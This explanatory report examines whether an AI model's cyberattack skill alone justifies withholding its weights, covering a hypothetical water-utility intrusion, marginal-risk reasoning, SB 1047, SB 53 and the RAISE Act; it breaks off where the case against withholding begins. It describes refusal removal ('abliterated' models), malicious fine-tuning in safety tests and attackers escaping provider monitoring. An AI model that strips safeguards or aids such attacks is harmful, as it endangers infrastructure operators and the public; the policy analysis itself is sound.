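# Cyberattack capability as the sole reason to withhold AI model weights

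## Model weights, software vulnerabilities and cyberattacks

AI models that write code can also find mistakes in it, and the most capable can turn some of those mistakes into working attacks. A developer that offers such a model over the internet can monitor how customers use it and cut off those who abuse it. If the developer instead publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone can run the model unsupervised. Since 2024, legislators in California, China's Ministry of Commerce and the companies that build these models have each had to take a position on how much a model's skill at cyberattacks should count against publishing its weights.

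### Weights and open release

A language model converts text into numbers, passes them through a long series of multiplications and additions, and converts the result back into text. The weights, also called parameters, are mostly the multipliers. Training adjusts them little by little until the model predicts text and completes practice tasks well. Models have billions of weights, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, and the largest now have far more. The Beijing developer Moonshot AI places its Kimi K3.1 Pro in the three-trillion class, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. Training so many weights takes an enormous amount of computing, but copying them afterwards is no harder than copying any other very large file.

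The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own computers. Users send requests to those computers and receive only the model's answers. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, run them on their own or rented hardware, and alter them. People usually alter them by fine-tuning, which means continuing the training on examples they choose, at a small fraction of the original training cost.

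*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) distinguishes "open-weight" from "open-source" models because most developers who publish weights withhold the training data or part of the code, so outsiders can use and modify the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch. The weights matter most for misuse. Licences can forbid certain uses, but enforcement is weak. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but its models were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes.

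There are good reasons to want open weights. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for dangerous abilities, lists several: an organisation can host the model privately without sending data to the provider, adapt it to a particular task, pay only for computing, and rely on a version that no provider can change or retire.

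That last advantage also makes misuse harder to control. Every request to a closed model passes through the developer's machines, so the developer can log requests, run classifiers (programs that flag or block dangerous ones), limit how much any one customer asks, ban accounts and withdraw the model. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (De Gregorio, 2025) concludes that many such measures become largely irrelevant once users run the model themselves. Investigators also find it harder to trace an attack to a particular model, because only the attacker has a record of its use.

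A developer can delete its weights from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, but copies would remain online. For that reason, Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* concludes that a later withdrawal would have no practical effect. Updates fail for the same reason. Suppose researchers discover, a month after release, that a model helps with a kind of attack nobody had tested for. The developer of a closed model can tighten the safeguards for every user at once, but if the weights are open, people who mean harm can keep the old version even after the developer publishes a corrected one. A company that withholds weights this year can still publish them next year, but it cannot reverse a release.

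Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, remains in the weights after release, but AISI describes it as "often easily reversible" for anyone who has the weights. CBS News found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face by searching for "abliterated", the usual word for a model with its refusals removed.

### One flaw, from discovery to repair

A hypothetical example shows where a model could make a difference. A company sells a program that lets a water utility's engineers log in to its network from home. Because of a programmer's mistake, the program lets people log in without a password under rare conditions. The mistake is a vulnerability, a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone do something they should not be able to do. It has been in the code for six years, and nobody knows about it.

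In March a criminal group finds the vulnerability. The group still has to build an exploit, a working way to use it. This can take longer than the discovery did, since an early attempt may only crash the program, or may work against one version and fail against the next. At this point the vulnerability is a zero-day, meaning that there is no patch yet for the utility's staff to install.

In April the group uses its exploit to break into an office computer, in the part of the network that handles email and billing. From there the attackers could already steal customer records or lock files for ransom. The water supply depends on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps, turbines and valves, which a careful utility keeps on a separate network. To disrupt the supply, the attackers have to move from machine to machine unnoticed, cross into the control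 network, and understand the plant well enough to do more than set off an alarm. In this scenario they succeed and stop the pumps, but the operators switch to manual control and restore the supply after two days.

In May, an independent researcher finds the same flaw and reports it privately to the company that makes the program. The company reproduces the problem, writes a patch, checks that it breaks nothing else, and publishes it in June. The vulnerability is now an n-day, a publicly known flaw with a patch that many systems still lack. The patch also shows where the flaw was, so groups that did not know about it can start building their own exploits. The utility cannot interrupt its remote access at short notice, so it does not install the patch until September. A smaller utility in the next county, with one part-time technician, never installs it and remains vulnerable.

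A model could help at every step, and it could usually help either attackers or defenders. De Gregorio describes several of the uses below, for both sides.

| Step | What a model could do for an attacker | What a model could do for a defender |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Search code for flaws faster than people can | Run the same search before the software ships |
| Exploit | Write and debug the exploit | Show that a flaw is serious, so that the maker fixes it first |
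| Intrusion | Attempt entry at many organisations at once | Spot logins that do not fit the usual pattern |
| Movement inside the network | Plan and carry out a long chain of steps | Pick out the intruder's activity and isolate the affected machines |
| Damage | Explain unfamiliar industrial equipment | Help operators work out what changed and restore service |
| Report and patch | Study the patch and build an n-day exploit from it | Write the patch and test it |
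| Installation | Find systems that still lack the patch | Find those systems first and decide which to update soonest |

Attackers and defenders want nearly the same help from a model in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, so it is hard to give that help to one and deny it to the other. They differ in what they must do next. An attacker who wants to stop a utility's pumps must complete every step up to the damage, so a model that speeds up discovery tenfold adds little physical harm if intruders still cannot get from the billing office's computers to the control network. Defenders must install their patches, and a patch that a model helps write in an afternoon does not protect a utility until the utility installs it, which can take months.

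AISI tests models with short tasks that measure particular skills, such as finding vulnerabilities, and with cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model has to carry out a whole attack. The ranges start after the attacker has gained initial access to the network, and so far they have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts. Completing a range therefore shows that a model can move through a vulnerable network that nobody is monitoring.

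### Cyber uplift and marginal risk

If a gang tries to break into 100 small utilities in a month, it might succeed at 2 with its current tools and 10 with a new open-weight model. The model's cyber uplift, the increase in what an attacker can achieve with it compared with the tools the attacker already had, is then 8 intrusions a month. But if an older open-weight model, already on thousands of hard drives, would have got the gang into 9, the new release adds only 1. That 1 extra intrusion a month is the release's marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond what existing models, tools and public information already make possible.

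Uplift depends on the attacker. A state intelligence service with fifty specialists might break into the same 10 utilities without the model, which would at most save it time. De Gregorio expects people with basic technical knowledge to become capable of attacks they could not otherwise carry out, criminal syndicates to gain scale and speed, and states, which already have the capability, to gain mainly tempo. A single uplift figure for a model is therefore hard to interpret unless it specifies the attacker.

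Marginal risk depends on the baseline, and developers have used different baselines. In July 2025, OpenAI postponed the release of its open-weight model gpt-oss for more safety testing. It fine-tuned the model to perform malicious tasks, tested the result, and published the weights after concluding that gpt-oss was not "substantially" more dangerous than existing models, open or closed. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object that this standard changes as new models are released, and that OpenAI applied it to itself without outside oversight.

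DeepSeek, the Chinese company behind several of the most widely used open-weight models, published a more formal rule on 3 December 2026. 刘 (2026) reported in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that DeepSeek compares each new model with the strongest open-weight model and with the strongest model of any kind (the frontier). If the new model is weaker than the strongest open-weight model, DeepSeek may publish the weights after the applicable safety evaluation. If it matches or beats that model but remains behind the frontier, the company also requires further risk analysis, strict mitigations and specific approval. If it matches or beats the frontier, DeepSeek will publish the weights only if its evaluation shows a sufficient margin between the remaining risk and the limits it has set. DeepSeek runs these tests without the guardrails of its own online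 service, because the published weights do not include them.

Rules of this kind can miss harm that builds up over many releases. Suppose ten developers in turn each publish a model that lets the gang break into one more utility a month. Each release adds little to the risk from the one before, but together they raise the gang's monthly intrusions from 10 to 20. It is equally fair to object that once nine of those models are on the internet, withholding the tenth prevents only one intrusion a month and deprives every legitimate user of the model. There is also disagreement about whether the baseline should include closed models, since an attacker can use them only until the provider notices.

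### The question

Developers seldom withhold weights for one reason. DeepSeek's policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control (people becoming unable to steer, modify or shut down a system). Commercial motives can also play a part. When Alibaba kept its best model closed in the spring of 2026, Transpacifica interpreted the decision as business strategy. If a developer withholds a model on four grounds at once, an observer can infer little about the strength of any of them. The question here is whether cyber uplift alone is enough to justify withholding a model's weights.

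Withholding means any decision, voluntary or legally required, not to publish weights, either temporarily or permanently. Temporary withholding matters because of the open-weight lag, the time an open-weight model takes to match a capability that first appeared in a closed model. AISI measured a lag of four to seven months in mid-2026 and treats it as time for defenders with access to the closed models to prepare. A delay that long demands much less of a developer than permanent secrecy, so a weaker argument might justify it.

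Deciding whether to withhold weights also requires a threshold for harm. California's SB 1047 set one in its definition of "critical harm", which included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Critical infrastructure means systems such as power, water, health care and payments, whose failure would seriously harm safety or the economy. A two-day pump outage at one utility would fall far short of this threshold. The bill never became law, but its threshold is still useful for judging the events that followed.

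- 29 September 2024: Governor Gavin Newsom returns the bill unsigned in the Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024). He objects, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), that it targets only large and expensive models.
- January 2025: DeepSeek publishes a capable open-weight reasoning model. Observers have speculated ever since, writes Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models*, that Beijing will force developers to close their models.
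- July 2025: OpenAI postpones gpt-oss for the tests that Özcan and colleagues describe.
- 7 April 2026: Anthropic limits Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners, to give the software industry time to prepare, as Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, reports.
- 23 and 27 July 2026: AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, publish a test of Moonshot's Kimi K3, and Moonshot releases the weights four days later, according to Forkast.
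- 16 October 2026: China's Ministry of Commerce publishes draft export controls that would cover AI tools capable of attacking critical infrastructure, a proposal and not yet law, according to Infobae's *Alibaba, Tencent y Moonshot AI quitaron a sus nuevos modelos de IA* (2026).
- 24 October 2026: Moonshot announces Kimi K3.1 Pro, with cyber-related data removed from its training, and plans to publish the weights by 4 November, The Indian Express reports.
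- November 2026: Tencent releases Hy4 with reduced cyber functions, and by the middle of the month Alibaba has presented its newest flagship Qwen model without weights, according to Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*.

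## The harm thresholds in SB 1047 and later rules

SB 1047 would have barred the release of some AI models, and its definition of critical harm set a dollar threshold for damage from cyberattacks. The California Legislature passed the bill, by Senator Scott Wiener, at the end of August 2024, a month before the veto. The final text, *Senate Bill No. 1047* (California Legislature, 2024), lists four kinds of critical harm: mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; crimes by a model acting with limited human supervision; and other grave harms of comparable severity. Because any one of these was enough to block release, skill at cyberattacks alone could have kept a model from being released, even if it was useless for building weapons and never escaped its users' control.

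### A seven-part test for cyberattacks

The provision on cyberattacks fills only a few lines, but it depends on definitions and duties elsewhere in the bill. Together they form a test with seven conditions:

1. Training the model took more than 10^26 operations (single steps of arithmetic) and more than $100 million of computing at market prices. The bill calls this a "covered model".
2. There is a cyberattack, or a series of cyberattacks, on critical infrastructure.
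3. The result is mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage.
4. The model conducts the attack or provides precise instructions for conducting it.
5. The model causes the harm or "materially" enables it.
6. No exclusion applies. The most important exclusion is for harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.
7. At the time of release, there is an unreasonable risk that the model, or a copy or modified version of it, will cause or materially enable such a harm.

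Only the last condition decides whether a developer may release the model, and it requires the developer to forecast the risk before any attack has happened. A later attack that met all the other conditions would be strong evidence that the risk was real, but it would not prove that the developer should have judged the risk unreasonable at release.

The bill does not define "unreasonable risk", but it lists what a court should consider in deciding whether a developer took reasonable care: the quality of the developer's safety protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, how it compared with those of other developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer investigated the risk. None of these factors is conclusive. If a violation led to death, injury, property damage or theft, or to an imminent threat to public safety, the state could have sought a civil penalty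 of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model just over the size threshold, those maximums would be about $10 million and $30 million. The state could also have sought damages.

Legislators changed one word in the release rule over the summer. The version in *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a June hearing, barred release if there was an unreasonable risk that the model "can" cause or enable a critical harm. In the final version, "can" became "will". Many models can do things that nobody uses them for, so the final wording gives more weight to how likely attackers are to try, and to succeed.

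The bill's release rule covers making a model available for public use, whether through a paid service or as a download, and does not mention open weights. The same model could still have met the rule as a service and failed it as a download. The developer of a closed model could have counted its monitoring and classifiers among the safeguards that reduce the risk. But the bill also required developers to assess "post-training modifications", which explicitly include fine-tuning and the removal of safeguards, and anyone who downloads the weights can do both. For a model with strong cyber skills, the bill could in effect have required the developer to withhold the weights while still allowing it to sell access.

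### What counts as a series, as damage and as public information

Suppose a hundred unrelated gangs use the same open-weight model to attack a hundred hospitals, and each attack does $6 million of damage. Whether the $600 million total meets the threshold depends on the word "series". The June version referred to "a single incident or over multiple related incidents", which would have let a developer argue that unrelated gangs cause unrelated incidents. The final version dropped the word "related" and refers to a model conducting, or giving instructions for, a series of attacks. On one reading, the attacks only need to share a model, so all hundred count together. But in ordinary English, the parts of a series are connected in some way, and a court could have required a common attacker or a common plan. The choice between these readings is especially important for open weights, because any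 number of gangs can download them.

SB 1047 does not define "damage". If an attack stops a payments company for three days, shops that cannot take payments may lose far more than the company spends on repairs. The provision on cyberattacks requires only "damage", while the provision on crimes by a model requires death, great bodily injury, property damage or property loss. A lawyer could argue that "damage" therefore includes the shops' losses, because legislators wrote "property" where they had property in mind. The developer's lawyer could reply that indirect losses have no natural limit, and that legislators would have mentioned them if they had wanted to include them. Whether the same attack reaches the $500 million threshold can depend on who wins this argument. The bill also does not define "mass casualties", which later laws replaced with a number.

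SB 1047 defines critical infrastructure as systems whose loss would have a "debilitating effect" on security, the economy, health or safety in California. A large payments network would easily qualify, but a utility that serves a few thousand people in one valley might not, at least if the attack doesn't spread beyond it.

The requirement that the model conduct the attack or provide "precise instructions" narrows the provision and was absent from the June version. In the earlier example of the water utility, a model that ran the intrusion would be conducting the attack. A model that wrote a working exploit for the group to run probably provided precise instructions, since an exploit is literally a set of instructions. It is harder to classify a model that only pointed out the faulty code and left the group to build the exploit, or one that explained how the utility's pumps work.

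The bill excludes harm from information that is "reasonably publicly accessible by an ordinary person" from other sources. If someone has already publicly posted a working exploit, a model that repeats it adds nothing, and the exclusion probably applies. For many known flaws (n-days), however, only the description and the patch are public. An expert could build an exploit from the patch, but an ordinary person could not, so the finished exploit is new information even though it can be derived from public material. A developer therefore could not have dismissed n-day exploits just by pointing out that the flaws were known. If a model breaks into a network by itself, the harm comes more from its actions than from any information it supplies, so the exclusion hardly fits.

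### Attacks on ordinary businesses

A retailer's stock system is not critical infrastructure on any natural reading of the definition, but an attack on it could still have been a critical harm under the provision on crimes by a model. That provision has the same threshold of mass casualties or $500 million in damage, and it adds two conditions. The model must act with limited human oversight, intervention or supervision. Its conduct must also result in death, great bodily injury, or property damage or loss, and must be conduct that would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a human did it.

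For attacks on ordinary businesses, the bill's coverage depended on how closely a person supervised the model. A criminal might tell a model to extort money from retailers and leave it running for a month while it picks the targets, breaks in and destroys records when companies refuse to pay. If the property losses reach $500 million, the provision on limited human supervision applies. If the criminal instead chooses each target, reads each result and approves each step, that provision does not apply, and neither does the one on critical infrastructure, because the targets are retailers. A prosecutor would have to rely on the category of other grave harms "to public safety and security", which may not cover the bankruptcy of a chain of shops. Investigators may also find it hard to establish how closely the criminal supervised the model if it ran on the criminal's own computer.

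The June version of this provision applied only if the model acted "autonomously" and its conduct amounted to a serious or violent felony. The final version covers partly supervised models and a much longer list of crimes.

### How the drafts measured a model's contribution

An early version of SB 1047 explicitly took the attacker's alternatives into account. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (April 2024) describes a bill built on "hazardous capability", a covered model's ability to enable one of the listed harms if that harm would be "significantly more difficult to cause" without such a model. The cyber harm was at least $500 million of damage from attacks on critical infrastructure, and its definition did not yet mention casualties.

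This comes close to the idea of marginal risk, but the baseline is unusual because it is an attacker with no covered model. The gang in the earlier example could break into 2 utilities a month with its existing tools, 9 with an older open-weight model and 10 with the new one. If the older model was too small to be covered, the test compares 10 with 9, and the new release makes little difference. If the older model was covered, the test compares 10 with 2. A developer could have excused a release by citing what attackers could already do with search engines, hacking tools and small models, but not what they could do with a rival's equally dangerous large model.

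The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection removed this comparison in June because it gave strange results. For example, the committee said, the maker of a robot that went on a stabbing spree might escape the bill by arguing that he could just as easily have picked up a knife. Wiener and the bill's sponsors said the comparison was meant only to exempt information that people could find elsewhere, such as online, so the committee replaced it with a narrower exclusion for publicly accessible information. The committee called this solution imperfect, partly because information on the internet might have come from another advanced AI model.

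The final text deals with that problem by not counting covered models and their derivatives as public sources. Smaller models still seem to count, so the baseline is much the same as in April, but it now applies only to information. For everything else the bill relies on the words "materially enabled", which do not mention the attacker's alternatives. But it is difficult to decide whether help was material without asking what the attacker would have managed anyway, and a developer would surely have raised the point in court. The April test put that question first and required a significant difference, whereas the final test leaves it to the court and does not indicate how large the difference must be.

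A separate exclusion covers models combined with other software. If attackers connect a model to an existing hacking tool, the harm counts only if the model materially contributed to what the combination could do. For example, if someone used a powerful model to write the user manual for an old piece of malware, the model's developer would not be responsible for the malware.

### Copies beyond the developer's control

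Open-source developers worried more about how the bill treated copies of a model than about any dollar figure in it. Earlier drafts required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. The California Chamber of Commerce argued that this would impede open release and make developers liable for uses they could not control. It wanted the user who intended the harm to be liable instead. The June amendments, which the final bill kept, limited the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control, so developers did not have to be able to switch off copies that other people had downloaded.

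When deciding whether to release a model, the developer had to consider the risk from "covered model derivatives", including unmodified copies, copies combined with other software and certain fine-tuned versions, whether or not it would ever control them. Responsibility moved to another company only if that company fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million. The result was then a new covered model, and the company that fine-tuned it became its developer.

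The Assembly committee doubted that any developer could vouch for every version below that limit, which was nearly a third of the computing needed to qualify as a covered model. It cited a claim by OpenAI that its models begin to change their behaviour after 50 to 100 fine-tuning examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens (fragments of text). Leaked figures, which the committee warned might be unreliable, put the original training of GPT-4 at 13 trillion tokens. If these figures are right, fine-tuning can start to change a model with about one 65-millionth as much data as its original training used. This supports the decision to look at modified versions before release, but also shows how much the bill expected a developer to foresee.

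The June version of the bill counted any copy fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10^25 operations as a derivative. The final definition adds that the fine-tuning must have cost more than $10 million. Taken literally, this excludes cheap fine-tuning, the kind that people with downloaded weights are most likely to do. It looks like a drafting mistake, since the same phrase makes sense a few lines earlier, where it sets a minimum cost for a new covered model. The mistake might not have mattered much, because a developer still had to assess post-training modifications of every kind, and by releasing the original model it could have "materially enabled" harm caused with a cheaply altered copy.

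### What the veto rejected

Newsom objected to the way the bill selected models. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the large ones or more so, and that a law that ignored them could give the public "a false sense of security". He also complained that the bill applied stringent standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, without considering whether the system operated in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. In his message, he did not object to the $500 million figure, the causal test or the inclusion of cyberattacks. The governor's office listed threats to critical infrastructure among the "current, rapidly evolving risks" that the state should address, and Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

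The complaint about size is persuasive for cyberattacks, because a model that is good at finding vulnerabilities and poor at everything else might cost far less than $100 million to train. In June 2024 the most advanced models used about a tenth of the computing in the bill's definition, and the Assembly committee thought a model of that size might one day be able to cause a critical harm. The committee's remedy was to let regulators change the computing threshold from 2027, but they could not have changed the $100 million threshold.

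The complaint about context is harder to apply to open weights. A company that publishes weights cannot choose the setting in which people use them, so it has to judge the release by the worst uses that are reasonably likely. Neither complaint is about how much harm should count. Lawmakers could drop the size condition, as Newsom's argument suggests, and keep the other six as a standard for any model.

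### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

After the veto, Newsom convened a working group, whose June 2025 report became the basis for Wiener's next bill, SB 53. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after rejecting SB 1047. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from AGORA, an online collection of AI laws, reproduces the statute. The statute defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident.

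For cyberattacks, the model must also act "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", though the attack need not involve critical infrastructure. The provision therefore does not cover a criminal who asks a model for an exploit, checks it and launches the attack himself, however much damage it causes. SB 1047's provision on critical infrastructure had no such requirement, and its provision on crimes by a model required only that supervision be "limited".

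Legislators narrowed SB 53 late in the process. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), prepared for a July hearing, describes a version that applied to models able to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack" and added up losses over "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". By September the bill no longer covered assistance, schemes or courses of conduct, although its casualty threshold had fallen from more than 100 people to more than 50. The committee attributed the narrowing of the bill as a whole to "opposition concerns".

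The statute settles several of the questions that SB 1047 left open, mostly in the developer's favour. Separate attacks on a hundred hospitals are not a single incident, though one piece of malware that spreads to all of them might be. Damage means harm to tangible or intangible property and, according to the committee's September analysis, does not include a fall in share value. The statute is stricter than SB 1047 on public information. It excludes only information available in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, meaning any broadly trained, general-purpose model, so a developer cannot argue that an older open-weight model would have produced the same exploit.

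SB 53 requires developers to disclose risks but does not forbid them from releasing dangerous models. Developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a transparency report when they deploy a new one. Publishing weights counts as deployment, because the law's definition includes making a model available for others to copy and modify. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and publish a framework for identifying and managing it. The maximum civil penalty is $1 million. These large developers must comply with their own frameworks, but a company whose framework did not rule it out could disclose a serious risk and publish the weights on the same day.

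This leaves the choice of threshold largely to the company. It can base the threshold on expected damage, on what a model can do (as China's draft export controls would for tools capable of attacking critical infrastructure), or on a comparison with other models, as DeepSeek does. The $1 billion figure determines which risks the framework must address, but not when the company must keep a model's weights private.

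New York has adopted nearly the same rule as California. The state's RAISE Act originally used the term "critical harm", with a threshold of 100 deaths or $1 billion, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). It also had a more demanding causal test, under which the harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amendment on 27 March 2026 that takes effect on 1 January 2027, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports. The amendment, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, adopts California's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word. This includes the condition that the model carry out the cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, according to Davis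 Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

New York's amended RAISE Act requires safety plans, transparency reports and notice of incidents within 72 hours, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The amendment also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

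| Text | Amount of harm | The model's part in a cyberattack | Causal test | Effect on release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, spring 2024 draft | At least $500 million | Enables an attack on critical infrastructure | Harm "significantly more difficult to cause" without a covered model | Developer must "refrain" from release if an unreasonable risk remains |
| SB 1047, final text (vetoed) | Mass casualties or at least $500 million | Conducts an attack, or series of attacks, on critical infrastructure, or gives precise instructions | Model causes or materially enables the harm | Bans release if there is an unreasonable risk |
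| SB 53, July 2025 draft | Death or serious injury of more than 100 people, or more than $1 billion | Conducts or assists in any cyberattack | Developer's activity materially contributes, in one incident, scheme or course of conduct | Requires reports |
| SB 53, as enacted | Death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property | Carries out any cyberattack without meaningful human oversight | Developer's activity materially contributes, in a single incident | Requires reports and compliance with the developer's own framework |
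| RAISE Act, as amended | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Requires safety plans and reports |

In June 2024, the Assembly committee looked up the word "refrain" in the first row in a dictionary and concluded that the bill arguably required developers only to try their best not to release a dangerous model. The committee rewrote the sentence as a plain prohibition, which remained in the final text.

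These rules differ most on the attacks that are easiest to imagine with open weights. If criminals used a very large open-weight model to write an exploit, then shut down a payments network themselves and did $2 billion of damage, that would have been a critical harm under SB 1047. The cyberattack provisions of SB 53 and the RAISE Act would not apply, because people directed the attack. If the criminals left the model to carry out the attack unsupervised, all three would cover it, provided enough of the loss was property. If the unsupervised attack did $700 million of damage and killed or injured nobody, only SB 1047 would have covered it.

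## The arguments for and against withholding weights on cyber grounds alone

Lawmakers can put a figure of $500 million in damage into a bill without showing that publishing any model's weights would lead to that much damage, or that withholding them would prevent it. People who argue about open weights disagree on both points. Most of the arguments below date from the months after April 2026, when Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners. Several come from people who offer a premise that supports one side but reach the other side's conclusion.

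### The case for withholding

The argument draws on claims from several people:

1. A developer cannot reverse a release. AISI warns that publishing the weights of a highly cyber-capable model "creates a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".
2. One release serves any number of attackers, and nobody can watch them. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, compares an attacker's use of a closed model to "hiding in a panopticon", a prison where the guards can see into every cell. An attacker who runs an open-weight model escapes that surveillance.
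3. Attackers need only one flaw that works, whereas defenders have to fix them all. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, whom Nathan Lambert quotes in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), expected Mythos to give attackers "a cornucopia of zero-day exploits".
4. Organisations, including those that run critical infrastructure, install patches slowly. Aspen Digital, a programme of the Aspen Institute, calls the routine of finding, disclosing and patching flaws over weeks and months "fundamentally broken".
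5. A delay gives defenders time. AISI describes the open-weight lag as "preparation time" for those with access to the strongest closed models.
6. Without that time, the damage would outweigh the benefits of open weights. Anthropic warned in April that the fallout from the spread of such capabilities "could be severe", and the podcast host Rob Wiblin said that Mythos in the hands of criminals or hostile states "would be an actual disaster".

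The conclusion is that a developer should withhold the weights of a model with strong enough cyber skills, at least until defenders have had time to prepare, even if the model is otherwise harmless.

AISI's word "irreversible" describes how long the risk lasts, not how large it is. Publishing a weak model is just as irreversible as publishing a strong one. Irreversibility matters because a developer who withholds weights for too long can still publish them, but one who publishes too early can't take them back. This is a good reason for caution, but only if there is a real chance of serious damage.

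Many attackers could use a big open-weight model, but not all of them, because they would need the computers to run it. In *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, published in April in his newsletter Interconnects, the AI researcher Lambert guessed that a model of Mythos's size might need around 100 of Nvidia's H100 chips, at about $10,000 a day. He warned readers not to rely on the figure. Two months later Saxe wrote that eight of the newer H200 chips could run GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and that compressed versions would need less hardware. He also expects criminals to sell access to models they host, as they already sell malware and stolen passwords. Costs like these would deter a curious teenager, but a ransomware gang that expects a six-figure payment could afford $10,000 a day for a week.

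People in computer security often say that attackers need only one flaw, and simple arithmetic supports this. Suppose a program contains 100 flaws, any of which would let an attacker in, and its makers have fixed 95 of them. If a gang finds 10 of the 100 at random, it has a 42% chance of finding at least one that is still unfixed. If many gangs using the same downloaded model find 50 between them, the chance rises to 97%. But the gangs' searches would not be random if the makers had used the same model. Searches with the same model tend to turn up the same flaws, so the 95 that the makers fixed would include most of those the gangs could find.

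A working flaw is also only the start of an attack. In the earlier water utility example, the group that got in through the remote-access program still had to cross into the control network unnoticed. Defenders of a well-monitored network need to notice only one alarm to detect an intruder, but a utility with one part-time technician may have no alarms.

The Idaho National Laboratory (INL) is more pessimistic about defence in general. Its commentary on Mythos describes the contest between attackers and defenders as a treadmill that AI has made faster, and warns that defenders can stay ahead through greater software skill for only so long. If that is right, attackers will gain an advantage, as the argument for withholding assumes, but a few extra months of patching would not solve the problem.

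Delaying a release helps defenders only if they can use a comparable model in the meantime and repair the flaws it finds. By the time an open-weight model matches last winter's closed models, defenders have had several months to use those models, so anyone who wants its developer to wait longer has to explain why those months were not enough. For equipment that nobody ever patches, no delay is long enough, so the argument supports withholding the weights permanently. A rival developer can also end the delay at any time by publishing the weights of an equally capable model.

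### Who accepts the conclusion

In August 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander asked in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* who was leading the campaign against open weights, and answered "Nobody's admitted to it". He wrote that most AI safety organisations had stayed quietly neutral. The people and institutions that come closest to arguing for withholding weights on cyber grounds alone generally make a weaker claim or have reasons beyond cyberattacks.

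Two of the premises above come from AISI, which describes the task as balancing the benefits of open models against security. It recommends combining measures in training, safeguards, auditing and access, but does not call for developers to withhold weights.

Anthropic kept Mythos from the public largely because of its cyber capabilities, yet its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 27 July that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, he called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good and proposed mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks. Alexander found Anthropic's position ambiguous because the industry expected open-weight models to have dangerous hacking capabilities within a year. Guillaume Princen, Anthropic's head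 of international, later said that open-weight models carry "more risk by definition", according to Cybernews' *Open-weight AI models test cybersecurity defenses*. A developer could agree with him and still publish if the extra risk is small.

Mowshowitz goes further in *AI #179 Part 2*, arguing that no law can let anyone publish any open model under any circumstances and also deal with catastrophic risks, "including cyber threats". The logic is sound, since a law that never blocks a release cannot stop a dangerous one. But legislators have to decide which of the two aims to give up, and Mowshowitz's reasons for restricting frontier models extend well beyond cyberattacks.

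The writer Sinead Bovell comes closer to a purely cyber argument. She wrote that Anthropic was right to withhold Mythos if its claims about the model were even roughly correct, though she was uneasy about leaving such decisions to one company. She was discussing access to a closed model, which Anthropic could have monitored and switched off. Anyone who thinks monitored access was too dangerous has an even stronger reason to oppose publishing the weights.

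The closest practical example is Z.ai, a company that normally publishes its models. It trained GLM-5.3 specifically to get better at finding vulnerabilities, and in August 2026 it gave access only to selected security partners, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai said the model's improved skill at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities called for safety testing before it released the weights. Z.ai then published them within about a month. This shows that a developer can delay release because of cyber skill alone, but not whether the delay prevented any attacks.

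### The case against withholding

The opposing argument also has to be pieced together:

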